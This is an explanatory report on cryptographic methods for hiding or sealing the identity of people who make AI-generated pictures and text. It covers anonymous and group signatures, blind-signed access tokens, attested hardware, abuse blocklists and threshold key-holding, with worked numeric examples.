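The closest measurements come from *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026), which puts proofs into C2PA files to hide assertions, not signers. Its software replaces a photograph's location with a proof that the photograph was taken within a certain distance of a public point. With the PLONK proof system, a laptop made a 768-byte proof in 0.64 seconds and checked it in 0.22 seconds. Another proof system, Groth16, needed only 256 bytes on a simpler test, but it requires a new trusted setup (a one-off ceremony that generates its public values) for every kind of statement.

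Proving a statement about a certificate with the same software would take far too long, although the proof would stay small. The location proof involved 334 constraints, the elementary equations that a proof system checks. In another of their experiments, a statement with about 4,100 constraints took 87 seconds. Hashing 64 bytes with SHA-256 takes something like 30,000 constraints in common tools, so a 640-byte certificate would need about 300,000 for hashing alone, and checking signatures would add more.

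Designers have therefore built systems specifically for existing credentials. W3C's *CCG Weekly 2025-04-29* (2025) records a presentation to the credentials group on a system that can handle revocation and hide which authority issued a credential. The presenters demonstrated it by verifying a birthday.

### Five holders or fifty thousand

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) that the anonymity set for these proofs is all the users who obtained credentials. Its size depends on how many customers the issuer has, not on the mathematics.

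Suppose the developer of the satirist's program has registered five copies. From a perfect proof of membership, the minister's office learns only that one of five people made the picture, which leaves 2.3 bits of uncertainty. If two of the five were on a plane that evening and two have never shown any interest in politics, the office can infer that the fifth made it. With 50,000 registered copies, the uncertainty is 15.6 bits, and the office would need other clues from the file.

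The creation time can help identify the signer. If 2% of copies are running at any given minute, and the developer can tell which because the program contacts the developer's server, the time on the minister's picture narrows 50,000 possible makers to about 1,000. If the satirist's credential also disclosed a region where one holder in 200 lives, about five would remain, as few as in the small group.

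Repeated posts weaken anonymity even more. The signatures on the satirist's pictures are unlinkable, but the pictures appear under one pseudonym, so an observer knows that they have the same maker. Each creation time rules out the copies that were not running then. If holders use the program at independent times, one picture leaves about 1,000 other possible makers, two leave 20, and three leave 0.4 on average. The decline would be slower in practice because people have similar habits and would mostly use the program in the evening. Recording only the date would help a great deal. If 60% of holders used the program on an average day, it would take about 23 pictures to get down to 0.4.

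A proof can also enlarge the group of possible signers by showing that an authority on a published list certified the signer, without revealing which one. A camera maker with five customers could then hide them among the customers of every maker on the list.

Awan and Collomosse warn of a similar problem with hidden locations. If a service answered any question about distance, an adversary could keep asking and narrow down the location each time. If every answer halved the possible area, about 18 questions would reduce an area the size of the United Kingdom to one square kilometre.

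### Nobody to hold responsible

Anonymous signatures also protect people who lie. If a real photograph showed a minister asleep in parliament, an aide with a registered copy of the program could extract its credential and use it to sign the photograph as AI-generated. With an ordinary certificate, the developer could find out whose copy signed it and revoke that certificate, but with a BBS proof or a hidden certificate, nobody could tell whose copy it was.

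Google's attestation reduces this risk on phones, because its authority certifies only keys that the security chip created for a registered app. A program on a laptop gives a much weaker guarantee if the user controls the whole machine.

Revocation works with hidden certificates, but only if someone has identified the credential to revoke. In the system presented to the W3C group, the issuer signs consecutive pairs of revoked identifiers. A holder could then prove that their own identifier falls between the two in some pair, and so is not on the list, without revealing it. But the aide's signature does not disclose an identifier that the developer could add to the list. Group signatures solve this by letting a designated party reveal the signer, but this reduces the signer's privacy.

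### The weaknesses reported in December 2026

The elliptic curves behind these schemes came into doubt on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms affected. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

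More detailed hints came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advised operators of national security systems to record where they use certain methods. These include EdDSA signatures, all pairing-based cryptography, and most elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that curves of about 256 bits are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda counts BLS12-381 among them despite its name, because the relevant number for that curve has 255 bits. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, draws less confident conclusions from the list, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, an older method that does not use curves.

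If Valsorda is right, BBS is directly affected, because someone who could calculate *x* from the public key *W* could issue themselves credentials and sign any file as a member of group G. One-use certificates and hidden certificates would also be open to forgery where they use the curve P-256. *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg* on docs.rs, which documents a 2024 version of C2PA's software library, lists seven signature types, including one that normally uses P-256 and one that is a form of EdDSA. PLONK and Groth16 also rely on pairings, and Awan and Collomosse ran their proofs on a curve of similar size. A forger who broke that curve could produce proofs of false statements.

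The signer's anonymity does not depend on the same calculation, because *A*′ could have come from any member's signature and even unlimited computing power would not reveal whose. Cloudflare says more generally that BBS is vulnerable to quantum computers, but that some anonymous schemes would keep users unlinkable even after such computers exist. The satirist's old pictures would therefore stay anonymous if the scheme were broken, but new signatures from the group would no longer prove origin.

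Hidden certificates would be easier to repair than BBS. C2PA's list also includes RSA and P-384, which the NSA still accepts as interim choices. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring, the problem underlying RSA. An authority could issue RSA or P-384 certificates, and developers could prove statements about them with a system based on hash functions instead of pairings. BBS in the form described here requires pairings, so it would need at least a larger curve.

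Devices are harder to change. Garrett (2026) concludes in *What do we do with keys?* that P-256 is probably weak but that nobody outside knows how weak. Most security chips in PCs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and a short form of RSA. If the satirist's program keeps its key in such a chip, the only alternative to P-256 may be the short RSA key, which is much slower to sign with.

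## Can the AI company itself be kept from knowing?

Hiding the signer stops readers from learning who made a file, but an image service doesn't need a mark to find out. It received the satirist's prompt from a logged-in account and produced the picture. If it kept the picture, or even a short description of it, it can match the file to the account.

### Finding an output in the company's records

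Text is the easier case. A provider that logs its chatbot's answers can index them, for instance by storing a hash of every run of eight consecutive words with the account that received it. The satirist's 200-word press release contains 193 such runs. Several accounts may match a single run, but only one is likely to match most of the 193.

The index can still match lightly edited text. If the satirist replaces one word in 20 at random, each run has a 66% chance of surviving, so about 128 of the 193 would still match. If they replace one word in three, seven or eight runs should survive. A translation or a thorough paraphrase would leave almost no matches. A log also works on computer code and factual passages, where a watermark has few word choices to alter.

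Images and sound need a fingerprint, because compression changes nearly every byte of a file and therefore its hash. One simple method shrinks a picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour to the right. The resulting 64 bits hardly change when someone compresses or resizes the picture. Cropping changes more of these bits, so newer systems use a neural network to describe the picture's content. For sound, software can record which frequencies are loudest from moment to moment, as music-recognition apps do.

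Ten billion of these 64-bit fingerprints would take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A company could therefore delete every picture it makes and still recognise them all, so a promise not to store images doesn't guarantee that the company can't trace them.

Fingerprints this short produce false matches for the same reason that 64-bit account marks do, and longer ones help in the same way.

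### How long the records last

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes what the company keeps. When a ChatGPT user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. The 30-day period also applies by default to software developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface. OpenAI never logs prompts or answers for business customers using its service under a "Zero Data Retention" agreement.

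Proton, a privacy software company, promises that it doesn't log questions to its assistant, Lumo, or the replies, and that only the user's device can decrypt saved chats. Lumo's code is open source, but published code alone doesn't show what is running on a company's server.

Anthropic announced a scheme called EFS for business customers in September 2026. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, EFS stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. If an employee leaks an AI-written memo, the employer would therefore hold the evidence instead of Anthropic.

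Courts can override all these periods. In May 2025, Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organisations, and it applied even where the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI formally objected that this threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, 2025).

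The judge soon clarified that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise. It also didn't affect Zero Data Retention customers, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. So a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 would still have been stored after the 30-day limit had passed and the order had ended. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access this data, and only to meet legal obligations.

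The news organisations wanted evidence of copying, but an order to preserve outputs also preserves the means of matching them to accounts. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the lawsuit also compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

### Buying access with a blind signature

A court can't order a company to preserve information about who generated what if the company never had it. But AI services have reasons to want that information. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) lists charging users, complying with rules and training on user data.

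*Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) solves the charging problem with a signature that a bank can put on something it cannot see. The usual comparison is to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, and the signature comes through onto the slip inside.

In the RSA version, the service publishes an exponent *e* and a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. It keeps another exponent, *d*, secret. Raising any number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back, modulo *n* (the remainder after division by *n*). The satirist's software picks a random token *m* and a second random number *r* to hide it. The last column uses *n* = 55, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 12 and *r* = 7.

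| Step | Who | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Satirist | z = m · rᵉ mod n | 12 × 7³ mod 55 = 46 |
| Sign | Service | b = zᵈ mod n | 46⁷ mod 55 = 51 |
| Unblind | Satirist | s = b · r⁻¹ mod n | 51 × 8 mod 55 = 23 |
| Redeem | Service | Check that sᵉ mod n = m | 23³ mod 55 = 12 |

The satirist pays at the signing step, when the service may know who they are. Since *b* equals *m*ᵈ · *r*, the satirist can unblind it by multiplying by the inverse of *r*. (The inverse of 7 is 8, because 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves 1 when divided by 55.) Later the satirist presents the token, 12, and its signature, 23, without logging in. The service checks the signature, adds 12 to a list of spent tokens and makes the picture.

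The service received 46 at the sale and 12 at redemption, and nothing connects the two numbers. A customer with token 2 and hiding number 12 would also have sent 46, because 2 × 12³ leaves a remainder of 46. Every possible token has a hiding number that would produce 46, so even a company with unlimited computing power couldn't work out who bought this one.

A modulus of 55 is insecure because anyone can factor it. Real keys have 2,048 bits or more, and the software hashes and pads the token before blinding it. *RSA Blind Signatures*, by Denis, Jacobs and Wood, specifies the full procedure for engineers. It cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, a customer can't produce more valid tokens than the number of signatures they obtained.

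A dishonest service could also undermine the customer's anonymity by publishing a specially constructed public key and using it to learn tokens that are easy to guess, so Denis and colleagues recommend adding 32 random bytes to each token. They warn that malicious software on the customer's side could hide information, such as the customer's internet address, in values that are supposed to be random. If the service gave each customer a different public key, the key would identify the customer, so all customers need to see the same one.

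The marks don't have to change. The service can add its usual watermark to the minister's picture, sign it with the company certificate and store the prompt and output forever. The generation record then leads only to a spent token.

### Payment, timing and network address

Persona's *Blind RSA*, documentation from an identity-checking company that uses these signatures, explains that a signer who saw the tokens could match their issue to their use. Blinding removes the mathematical link, but timing may still connect the two. If the satirist buys one token at 21:46 and someone redeems one at 21:47, the service can make a good guess that it was the satirist. Buying a hundred tokens and using them over several months makes guessing harder. As with anonymous signatures, though, buyers have little anonymity if there are few of them.

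Bills can also identify people. Longer answers cost more to generate, so a system that refunds unused credit after each request creates a record of distinctive amounts. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a flat price for each combination of input and output size, so the billing system can't distinguish between requests in the same class. Customers would pay about 20% to 40% more, because most requests use less than the class allows. Flat prices also prevent a service from refunding too little, which an anonymous customer couldn't dispute without giving up their anonymity.

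The user's network address needs separate protection. A relay can hide it by forwarding messages, so that the service receives the relay's address instead. A single relay has the addresses of both the user and the service, so the Tor network sends traffic through several relays, each of which has only its neighbours' addresses. LLM-Tor combines Tor with blind signatures. A user buys credits, gets blind-signed tokens and redeems them over Tor, and the project's server then forwards the prompt to a commercial model.

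*PlanetServe* (2025) proposes using other users as relays. The software cuts a prompt into slices and sends each slice along a different path through three of these users. The computer that runs the model needs only some of the slices to rebuild the prompt. Its operator can normally read the prompt, but an optional mode hides it.

### The prompt gives people away

OA Chat, a chat program by doctoral students at Stanford and the University of Michigan, uses blind-signed tickets to get a fresh access key for each session. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* states that an observer couldn't tell whether 100 requests came from 100 people or one. The project doesn't claim to hide prompts, since the model provider has to read them.

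One of its creators, Ken Liu, distinguishes two kinds of sensitive prompt in a podcast interview, The Brave Technologist's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. Some prompts are sensitive only if the company knows who is asking, such as a question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, which many people might ask. Others identify the user by their content, such as a CV followed by an hour of therapy, no matter which access key is used. The satirist's request to depict a sleeping minister is of the first kind, but uploading their own photograph from the rally would put it in the second.

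Even ordinary prompts can reveal who wrote them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* with two collections of real conversations, one from programmers using coding agents and one from general chatbot users. They treated the earliest three quarters of each collection as history that the provider could link to known users and the latest quarter as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to an anonymous service on the same day. They used Google's embedding model to turn each conversation into 3,072 numbers representing its content, then searched for the known conversation closest to each anonymous one.

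In a test with only about 30 known programmers, the method identified 50% to 75% of them from at least one conversation, using settings that wrongly matched 10% of strangers. Random guessing identified 5% or less. Among 500 to 1,500 known chatbot users, the method identified up to 10%, compared with 1% or less for guessing. The median conversation in each collection had fewer than 60 words of user text.

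These figures are worrying for programmers, but a match would be weak evidence of a particular chatbot user's identity. If an anonymous service had 1,000 users whose history the provider knew and 1,000 whose history it didn't, the method might correctly name 100 of the first group and wrongly match 100 of the second, so at best half of the names would be right.

Pham and colleagues also sorted anonymous conversations into groups by author, without trying to name anyone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for crude baselines. So a provider can sometimes link OA Chat sessions even if the access keys are unlinkable. They also tested the project's tool for rewriting prompts, which replaces names with placeholders and removes quirks of style. It made almost no difference to how many users they identified.

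### Hardware that hides the prompt from its owner

Encryption can protect a prompt on its way to a company and on the company's disks, but the prompt is readable in memory while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing prevents this with processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it.

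To use such a machine safely, a customer needs to know what software it is running. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer, a procedure called remote attestation. The customer's device compares this hash with the hash of the published code. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with a key that only the attested program can use. The program generates the answer and encrypts it for the customer. If the code contains no logging step, the program keeps neither the prompt nor the answer.

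Apple, Google and Meta already run systems like this, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added the technique to a business product in September 2026 and plans to publish its full serving code for auditors. *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat* reports that the Brave browser now offers it for chats with GLM, an openly available model.

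On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The company hasn't given a date for general release (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

Attested hardware hides the prompt and answer, but a business customer still logs in, so OpenAI can know who asked and when. With OA Chat, the provider can see the prompt and answer but not who asked. The table compares what each design exposes.

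| System | Who can read the prompt | What can still point to the user |
|---|---|---|
| OA Chat | The model provider | Content of the prompts, and getting a ticket just before using it |
| LLM-Tor | LLM-Tor's server and the model provider | The same, plus LLM-Tor's record of who bought credits |
| PlanetServe, normal mode | The operator of the computer running the model | Content of the prompts, and relays that compare notes |
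| OpenAI Private Inference | By design, nobody at OpenAI | The customer's account, and when and how much it uses the service |

A service could combine the two approaches by accepting blind-signed tokens and running the model in attested hardware. PlanetServe comes closest to this with an optional mode that hides both the user and the prompt.

Attestation could also let outsiders check what a watermark's payload can hold. If the provider published the marking code and ran it in attested hardware, anyone could check that the code never receives an account number or sends fingerprints to a database.

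Users would still have to trust someone. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that the guarantees are weaker than those of end-to-end encryption, because they depend on the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the company's abuse monitoring. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reach a similar conclusion in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. TEEs are trusted execution environments, the sealed areas inside these chips.

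### What happens to abuse controls

Providers use accounts to ban people. If nobody has an account, someone who makes fake nude pictures of a classmate can come back the next day with another token.

Software inside the sealed environment can still refuse a prompt or block an output without knowing who the user is. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026, checks for misuse without letting staff read the content. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, describes it as a way to monitor customers whose data OpenAI discards immediately. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. OpenAI employee Tetali argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can improve both safety and privacy. But the arrangement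 relies on a business that can act on the alert, whereas an anonymous member of the public would only receive a warning about themselves.

Rate-limited tokens restrict how much one person can do. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) describes a credential that works as a token dispenser. A user gets it once and can then create up to a fixed number of tokens, which nobody can link to one another or to the dispenser. A limit of 100 tokens wouldn't stop someone who needs only one picture, but a spammer who wants a million would need 10,000 dispensers. Getting that many would be hard if each required a separate passport or payment card, but much easier if each required only an email address.

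A service can block an abusive user without learning who they are. In a common design, the user's credential contains a secret number *x*. In each session, the user's software picks a new random value *h* and sends the service the pair (*h*, *h*ˣ), calculated in a group where recovering *x* from the pair is infeasible. The pairs look unrelated, so the service can't tell which sessions came from the same person. If a session produces an abusive picture, the service adds its pair to a blocklist. Every returning user must then prove in zero knowledge that their *x* did not produce any pair on the list. The abuser can't do this, so the service refuses them access.

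The proof takes longer as the list grows, and a banned user who gets a second credential can start again. A wrongly banned user would also struggle to appeal without revealing which session was theirs. Above all, the ban comes after the first picture, and if the classmate's parents want to know who made it, the company can't tell them, even with the blocklist.

### Models on the satirist's own computer

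The simplest way to keep an AI company from knowing is to run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, on a home computer. Anyone can download such a model and use it without an account, token or relay. Liu argues that these models are now good enough for most personal questions, and that harder ones can go anonymously to a commercial service. The site that hosts the download may record who fetched it, but for a popular model that list would be enormous. The software that runs the model must also not send prompts to a company. Microsoft Paint's on-device generator, for example, sends each prompt to Microsoft.

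If the satirist fully controls the model, the problem is certifying that its pictures are AI-generated. Software adds most watermarks during or after generation, so someone who controls that software can delete the step. A developer can instead train a watermark into the model's parameters, so that the model produces marked pictures. Every copy would then produce the same mark, so the mark wouldn't identify the satirist unless the developer gave each customer a slightly different model. But someone with the parameters and a powerful enough computer can weaken the mark by training the model further.

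The satirist's own signature doesn't solve this either, so a picture made on a home computer may reach the public with no link to its maker and no reliable sign that AI made it. An arrangement like Brave's could keep most of the privacy, because it runs an openly available model in attested hardware that the user doesn't control. The operator could add a watermark there that the user couldn't switch off, and the same published code could show that the operator keeps no record of the picture.

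## Can identity be sealed and opened only by a court?

The anonymous signatures described earlier protect the satirist, but they also protect an aide who signs a genuine photograph of a sleeping minister as AI-generated. Group signatures are a compromise. Readers learn only that some registered user of an AI program signed the file, but the signature also carries that user's identity in encrypted form. Whoever holds the key can decrypt the identity, which cryptographers call "opening" the signature, and could promise to do so only when a court orders it.

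### How a group signature seals an identity

With a group signature, any member of a group can sign a message and anyone can check that a member signed it, but only a party with a special key can find out which one. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham credit the idea to Chaum and van Heyst. One use they had in mind was cars that broadcast a warning when they brake hard. Nearby cars need to know that the warning is genuine, but drivers don't want every message to identify their car.

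The credential resembles the BBS credential described earlier. Suppose the developer of the satirist's program runs the group. When the satirist joins, the developer picks a number *s* and gives the satirist's copy of the program *s* and the point *A* = 1/(*x* + *s*) · *P*, where *x* is the developer's secret key and *P* is a public point. The developer records in a register that *A* belongs to the satirist. A separate opener picks two secret numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, and publishes points *U*, *V* and *H* such that *k*₁*U* = *k*₂*V* = *H*.

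To sign a picture, the program picks new random numbers *a* and *b* and publishes

T₁ = aU,  T₂ = bV  and  T₃ = A + (a + b)H.

The last of these contains the satirist's *A*, hidden by (*a* + *b*)*H*. The program adds a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden point belongs to a credential issued by the developer. As with BBS, the proof works for only one picture. Without the proof, a dishonest user could encrypt a random point that matched no one, and the opener would discover this only months later.

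To open the signature, the opener calculates *T*₃ − *k*₁*T*₁ − *k*₂*T*₂. Since *k*₁*T*₁ is *aH* and *k*₂*T*₂ is *bH*, only *A* remains. The opener then needs the developer's register to learn whose *A* it is.

A signature has three points and six numbers. It took 192 bytes on the curves used in 2004 and would take 336 bytes on BLS12-381, slightly less than the BBS proof for the satirist's credential.

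Boneh and colleagues prove that signatures stay anonymous even to someone who has every member's credential. If the police seized the satirist's laptop and extracted the credential, they couldn't use it to test whether that copy had signed the minister's picture, though they might find the picture itself. The proof assumes that the attacker can't get the opener to open other signatures. Boneh and colleagues think this is reasonable because they expect operators to control access to opening carefully.

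In the basic scheme the developer creates everyone's credentials, so it could sign as the satirist. Boneh and colleagues describe a joining procedure that prevents this by having each user contribute a secret number that the developer never learns. A dishonest developer could still issue itself an extra credential and enter it in the register under the satirist's name. Each user could sign their own register entry when they join, to expose such false entries.

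### Three key holders out of five

If one organisation can open sealed identities alone, everyone's anonymity depends on it. In *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms*, Pattison and Hopper divide this power among several moderators using Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method. Their protocol, Cerberus, identifies the sender of a reported message only if enough moderators cooperate.

As a small example, suppose the key that opens the signature on the minister's picture is 13, and any three of five bodies should be able to recover it. The software picks a quadratic that equals 13 at zero, such as *f*(*z*) = 13 + 4*z* + 3*z*², calculates *f*(1) to *f*(5), and gives each body the remainder of one value after division by 23. Any three shares determine the quadratic, and therefore the key, *f*(0). Two bodies that pool their shares can't rule out any key, because for every possible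 key some curve fits both shares.

The satirist's account is number 30. The software publishes 2¹³ mod 47, which is 14, as the public key. To seal the account number, the program picks a random number, 6, and calculates 2⁶ mod 47 = 17. It also calculates a mask, 14⁶ mod 47 = 42, and adds it to the account number to get (30 + 42) mod 47 = 25. It then puts 17 and 25 in the file. To help open the seal, a body raises 17 to the power of its share.

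| Body | Share | Its result for this picture (17 to the power of the share, mod 47) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Court | 20 | 32 |
| 2. Data protection authority | 10 | 28 |
| 3. Journalists' union | 6 | 14 |
| 4. Bar association | 8 | 4 |
| 5. Digital rights group abroad | 16 | 16 |

Suppose the first three agree to the opening. For points 1, 2 and 3, *f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), so the mask is 32³ × 28⁻³ × 14 mod 47, which is 42. Subtracting 42 from 25 gives 30 (mod 47), which is the satirist's account.

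Nobody ever put the key together. The three results work only with the number 17, which the program chose for this picture, so they can't be used to open the identity sealed in the school newsletter. Real systems do the same with numbers hundreds of bits long, and both *k*₁ and *k*₂ in a group signature can be split this way.

With five moderators, Pattison and Hopper measured about 3 milliseconds to create a sealed identity and 0.9 milliseconds to open one. Cerberus's moderators check that each encrypted identity is genuine by looking at the identity and the random number used to encrypt it. A moderator who kept a copy of both could later recognise the sealed value and name the sender without help from the other four. A group signature replaces this check with a zero-knowledge proof, so nobody sees the identity when the user signs.

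### What encrypted messaging has tried

Most experience with identities that stay hidden until someone complains comes from end-to-end encrypted messaging, where the app's operator can't read the messages. WhatsApp and Messenger already use message franking, according to *Third-Party Moderation of Abuse Reports* (Gregoire, Schell and Eskandarian, 2026). Franking lets the platform verify that a message reported by its recipient is genuine. It identifies the immediate sender, which is little help if the message is a rumour that thousands of people have passed on.

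Researchers proposed "traceback" in 2019 to find where a reported encrypted message began. In *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh object that traceback also exposes the people who received the message along the way, and that the platform must store 32 bytes for every message. At 100 billion messages a day, roughly WhatsApp's volume, that is 3.2 terabytes daily. Their alternative, source tracking, identifies only the original sender, without storing data for each message. The faster of their two versions takes under 60 microseconds to find the source after a report and uses about 20 microseconds of server time per message delivered.

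*Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) extends the idea to apps that hide even who is sending a message. Of these designs, it is the closest to a sealed identity on an AI picture. The user collects tokens from a moderator in advance. Each token contains the user's encrypted identity and a single-use signing key, and carries the moderator's signature. The user's app uses one token per message and signs a value that ties the encrypted identity to the text. The token stays with the message however often people forward it. If a recipient reports the message, the moderator decrypts the identity.

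In *Towards secure computation for people*, Issa (2022) measured 380 bytes added to each sent message and about one millisecond added to the 36 milliseconds that delivery took between two Signal clients. Issa estimates that making 100 billion tokens a day would cost 35 cents, but at the dissertation's price per 10,000 tokens it would cost about $35. Pattison and Hopper build on the same analysis to estimate that Cerberus would cost under $100 a day. If each token takes 3 milliseconds to make, the cost at Issa's server price is closer to $1,800 a day, which a company the size of Meta could still easily afford.

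The satirist's program could collect tokens in the same way and put one in each picture's Content Credential, but three differences from messaging make this less attractive.

Bell and Eskandarian (2024), in *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging*, criticise early schemes for tracing messages because a single user could expose the author of a legitimate message they disliked. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021) proposes revealing the originator only after enough users have complained. That would stop one person acting alone. But while only recipients can report a private message, anyone can download a published picture and ask for its maker's name, so a minister's party could easily organise a few thousand complaints.

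Messaging designs also aim for deniability. In source tracking, only the platform can verify a report, so a leaked report proves nothing to outsiders. But strangers must be able to verify a mark that certifies AI origin, so once a court opened the signer's identity, the same signature would be lasting evidence against the satirist.

Finally, as Peale and colleagues point out, a user can defeat source tracking by retyping a message. Taking a screenshot does the same for a picture. A 336-byte group signature is about 2,700 bits, 20 times what SynthID-O can hold, so it has to be stored in metadata, which anyone can strip. A forger would remove it, so the people who remained traceable would mostly be those who saw no reason to hide.

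For AI output, a sealed identity is usually just a number in the provider's files. *CLaW* (2026) marks each image with its user's number, much as Jiang and colleagues' scheme did. Lin and colleagues say one aim of provenance is to trace a text to the person who prompted it, but the signature hidden in their texts is the provider's. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) lists secretly encoded identity among users' main complaints about Anthropic's text watermark. With a group signature, the published format would at least show that every file contains an encrypted identity.

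### A court order is not part of the calculation

The arithmetic in the example can guarantee that three of the five bodies took part, but not that a judge ordered them to, because the calculation doesn't depend on a warrant. The court requirement rests on the key holders' promise to open an identity only on a court's order, backed by whatever law applies to them at the time.

Governments have asked for similar arrangements before, usually under the name of exceptional access, in which everyone gets strong encryption but the authorities have a way in. There is a serious case for this. *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, a legal analysis, describes the view in law enforcement that such encryption stops platforms and governments from responding to child exploitation, scams and malware. But such systems have a poor record. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip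 for encrypted telephones, with each chip's key split between two federal agencies. The following year the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could fake the data that gave investigators access, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The proof in a group signature prevents that kind of forgery, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access itself. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

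A legislature can also widen the conditions for opening an identity. In 2021 Peale and colleagues noted that Brazil and India were considering laws to make messaging companies identify the sources of misinformation. A hostile prosecutor could call the minister's picture misinformation, especially if it had lost its AI label. The legislature wouldn't need the existing key holders' consent, because the program encrypts the identity to whatever public key it contains, and the developer can replace that key in an update.

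Strict technical conditions may not reassure people either. In 2021, Apple planned to scan users' photos for child abuse material and show moderators the matches only once there were enough of them. Scholars and advocates still objected, and Apple delayed the plan, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Technology May Bridge Privacy Debate on Encrypted Messaging*. Apple later dropped it.

Sealing identity also carries a cryptographic risk, because a group signature contains *A*, which could identify the satirist, whereas a BBS proof contains nothing that ever could. Anyone able to calculate *k*₁ from *U* and *H*, and *k*₂ from *V* and *H*, could open every signature the group had ever published. If Valsorda is right about the weaknesses reported in December 2026, that may already be feasible on BLS12-381. An attacker could then see which old pictures had the same maker and, with a copy of the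 register, name the makers.

### Which safeguards answer which objections

A public log would guard against secret openings. Each key holder would refuse to act until the request appeared in a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit, with the picture's hash, the date and the name of the court. If the list is built as a tree of hashes, as web certificate logs are, a holder can confirm that a list of a million entries includes the request by checking about 20 hashes. Investigators who need secrecy could publish only a hash of the entry at first and the entry itself six months later, and the public could still count the openings in the meantime.

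However, three of the five holders can do the calculation without logging it and leave no trace. The log is therefore complete only if no more than two of them would ever cheat.

Separate keys for separate pictures, as in the example's three results, limit how much one order exposes. Some group signatures also require a second party to release a key for a particular message before the opener can identify its signer. With traceable signatures, by contrast, the group manager can release a value that opens everything one suspect has signed while other members stay anonymous, as *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) explains. *Lacan* (2026) uses traceable signatures to make users of anonymous networks accountable. Such tracing suits an investigation of a prolific scammer, but an order about the minister's picture would also expose the rest of the satirist's work, including the newsletter.

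Expiring keys protect users against future governments. The holders could generate a new key every month and delete the old shares after a year, so a law passed in the third year could not make them identify who generated pictures in the first. At least three of the five would have to delete their shares for this to work, because any three shares are enough to open a signature. Expiry doesn't help if someone breaks the curve, because every downloaded copy still contains the encrypted identity. The developer would also have to delete its register, so that *A* no longer led to a name.

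Key holders outside government make coercion harder. If each of five bodies independently had a one in ten chance of giving in to improper pressure, three or more would give in about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single body. But five bodies in one country may all answer to the same legislature, which is why the example includes a group abroad. In a scheme by Gregoire and colleagues, messaging users choose among several vetted moderators. Given a similar choice, a satirist or a forger might pick a journalists' union.

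These measures deal fairly well with the objections about secret openings and already published pictures, provided that most key holders are honest. None of them prevents a new law from changing the terms for future pictures.

### The plain alternative

A provider can get a similar result with the random generation number described earlier, which only the provider's records link to an account. The table below compares this with a sealed identity that three of five bodies can open together.

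| | Random number | Sealed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trace the picture | The provider alone | Any three key holders, with the developer's register |
| What a state needs | One order to the provider | The cooperation of three holders and the developer |
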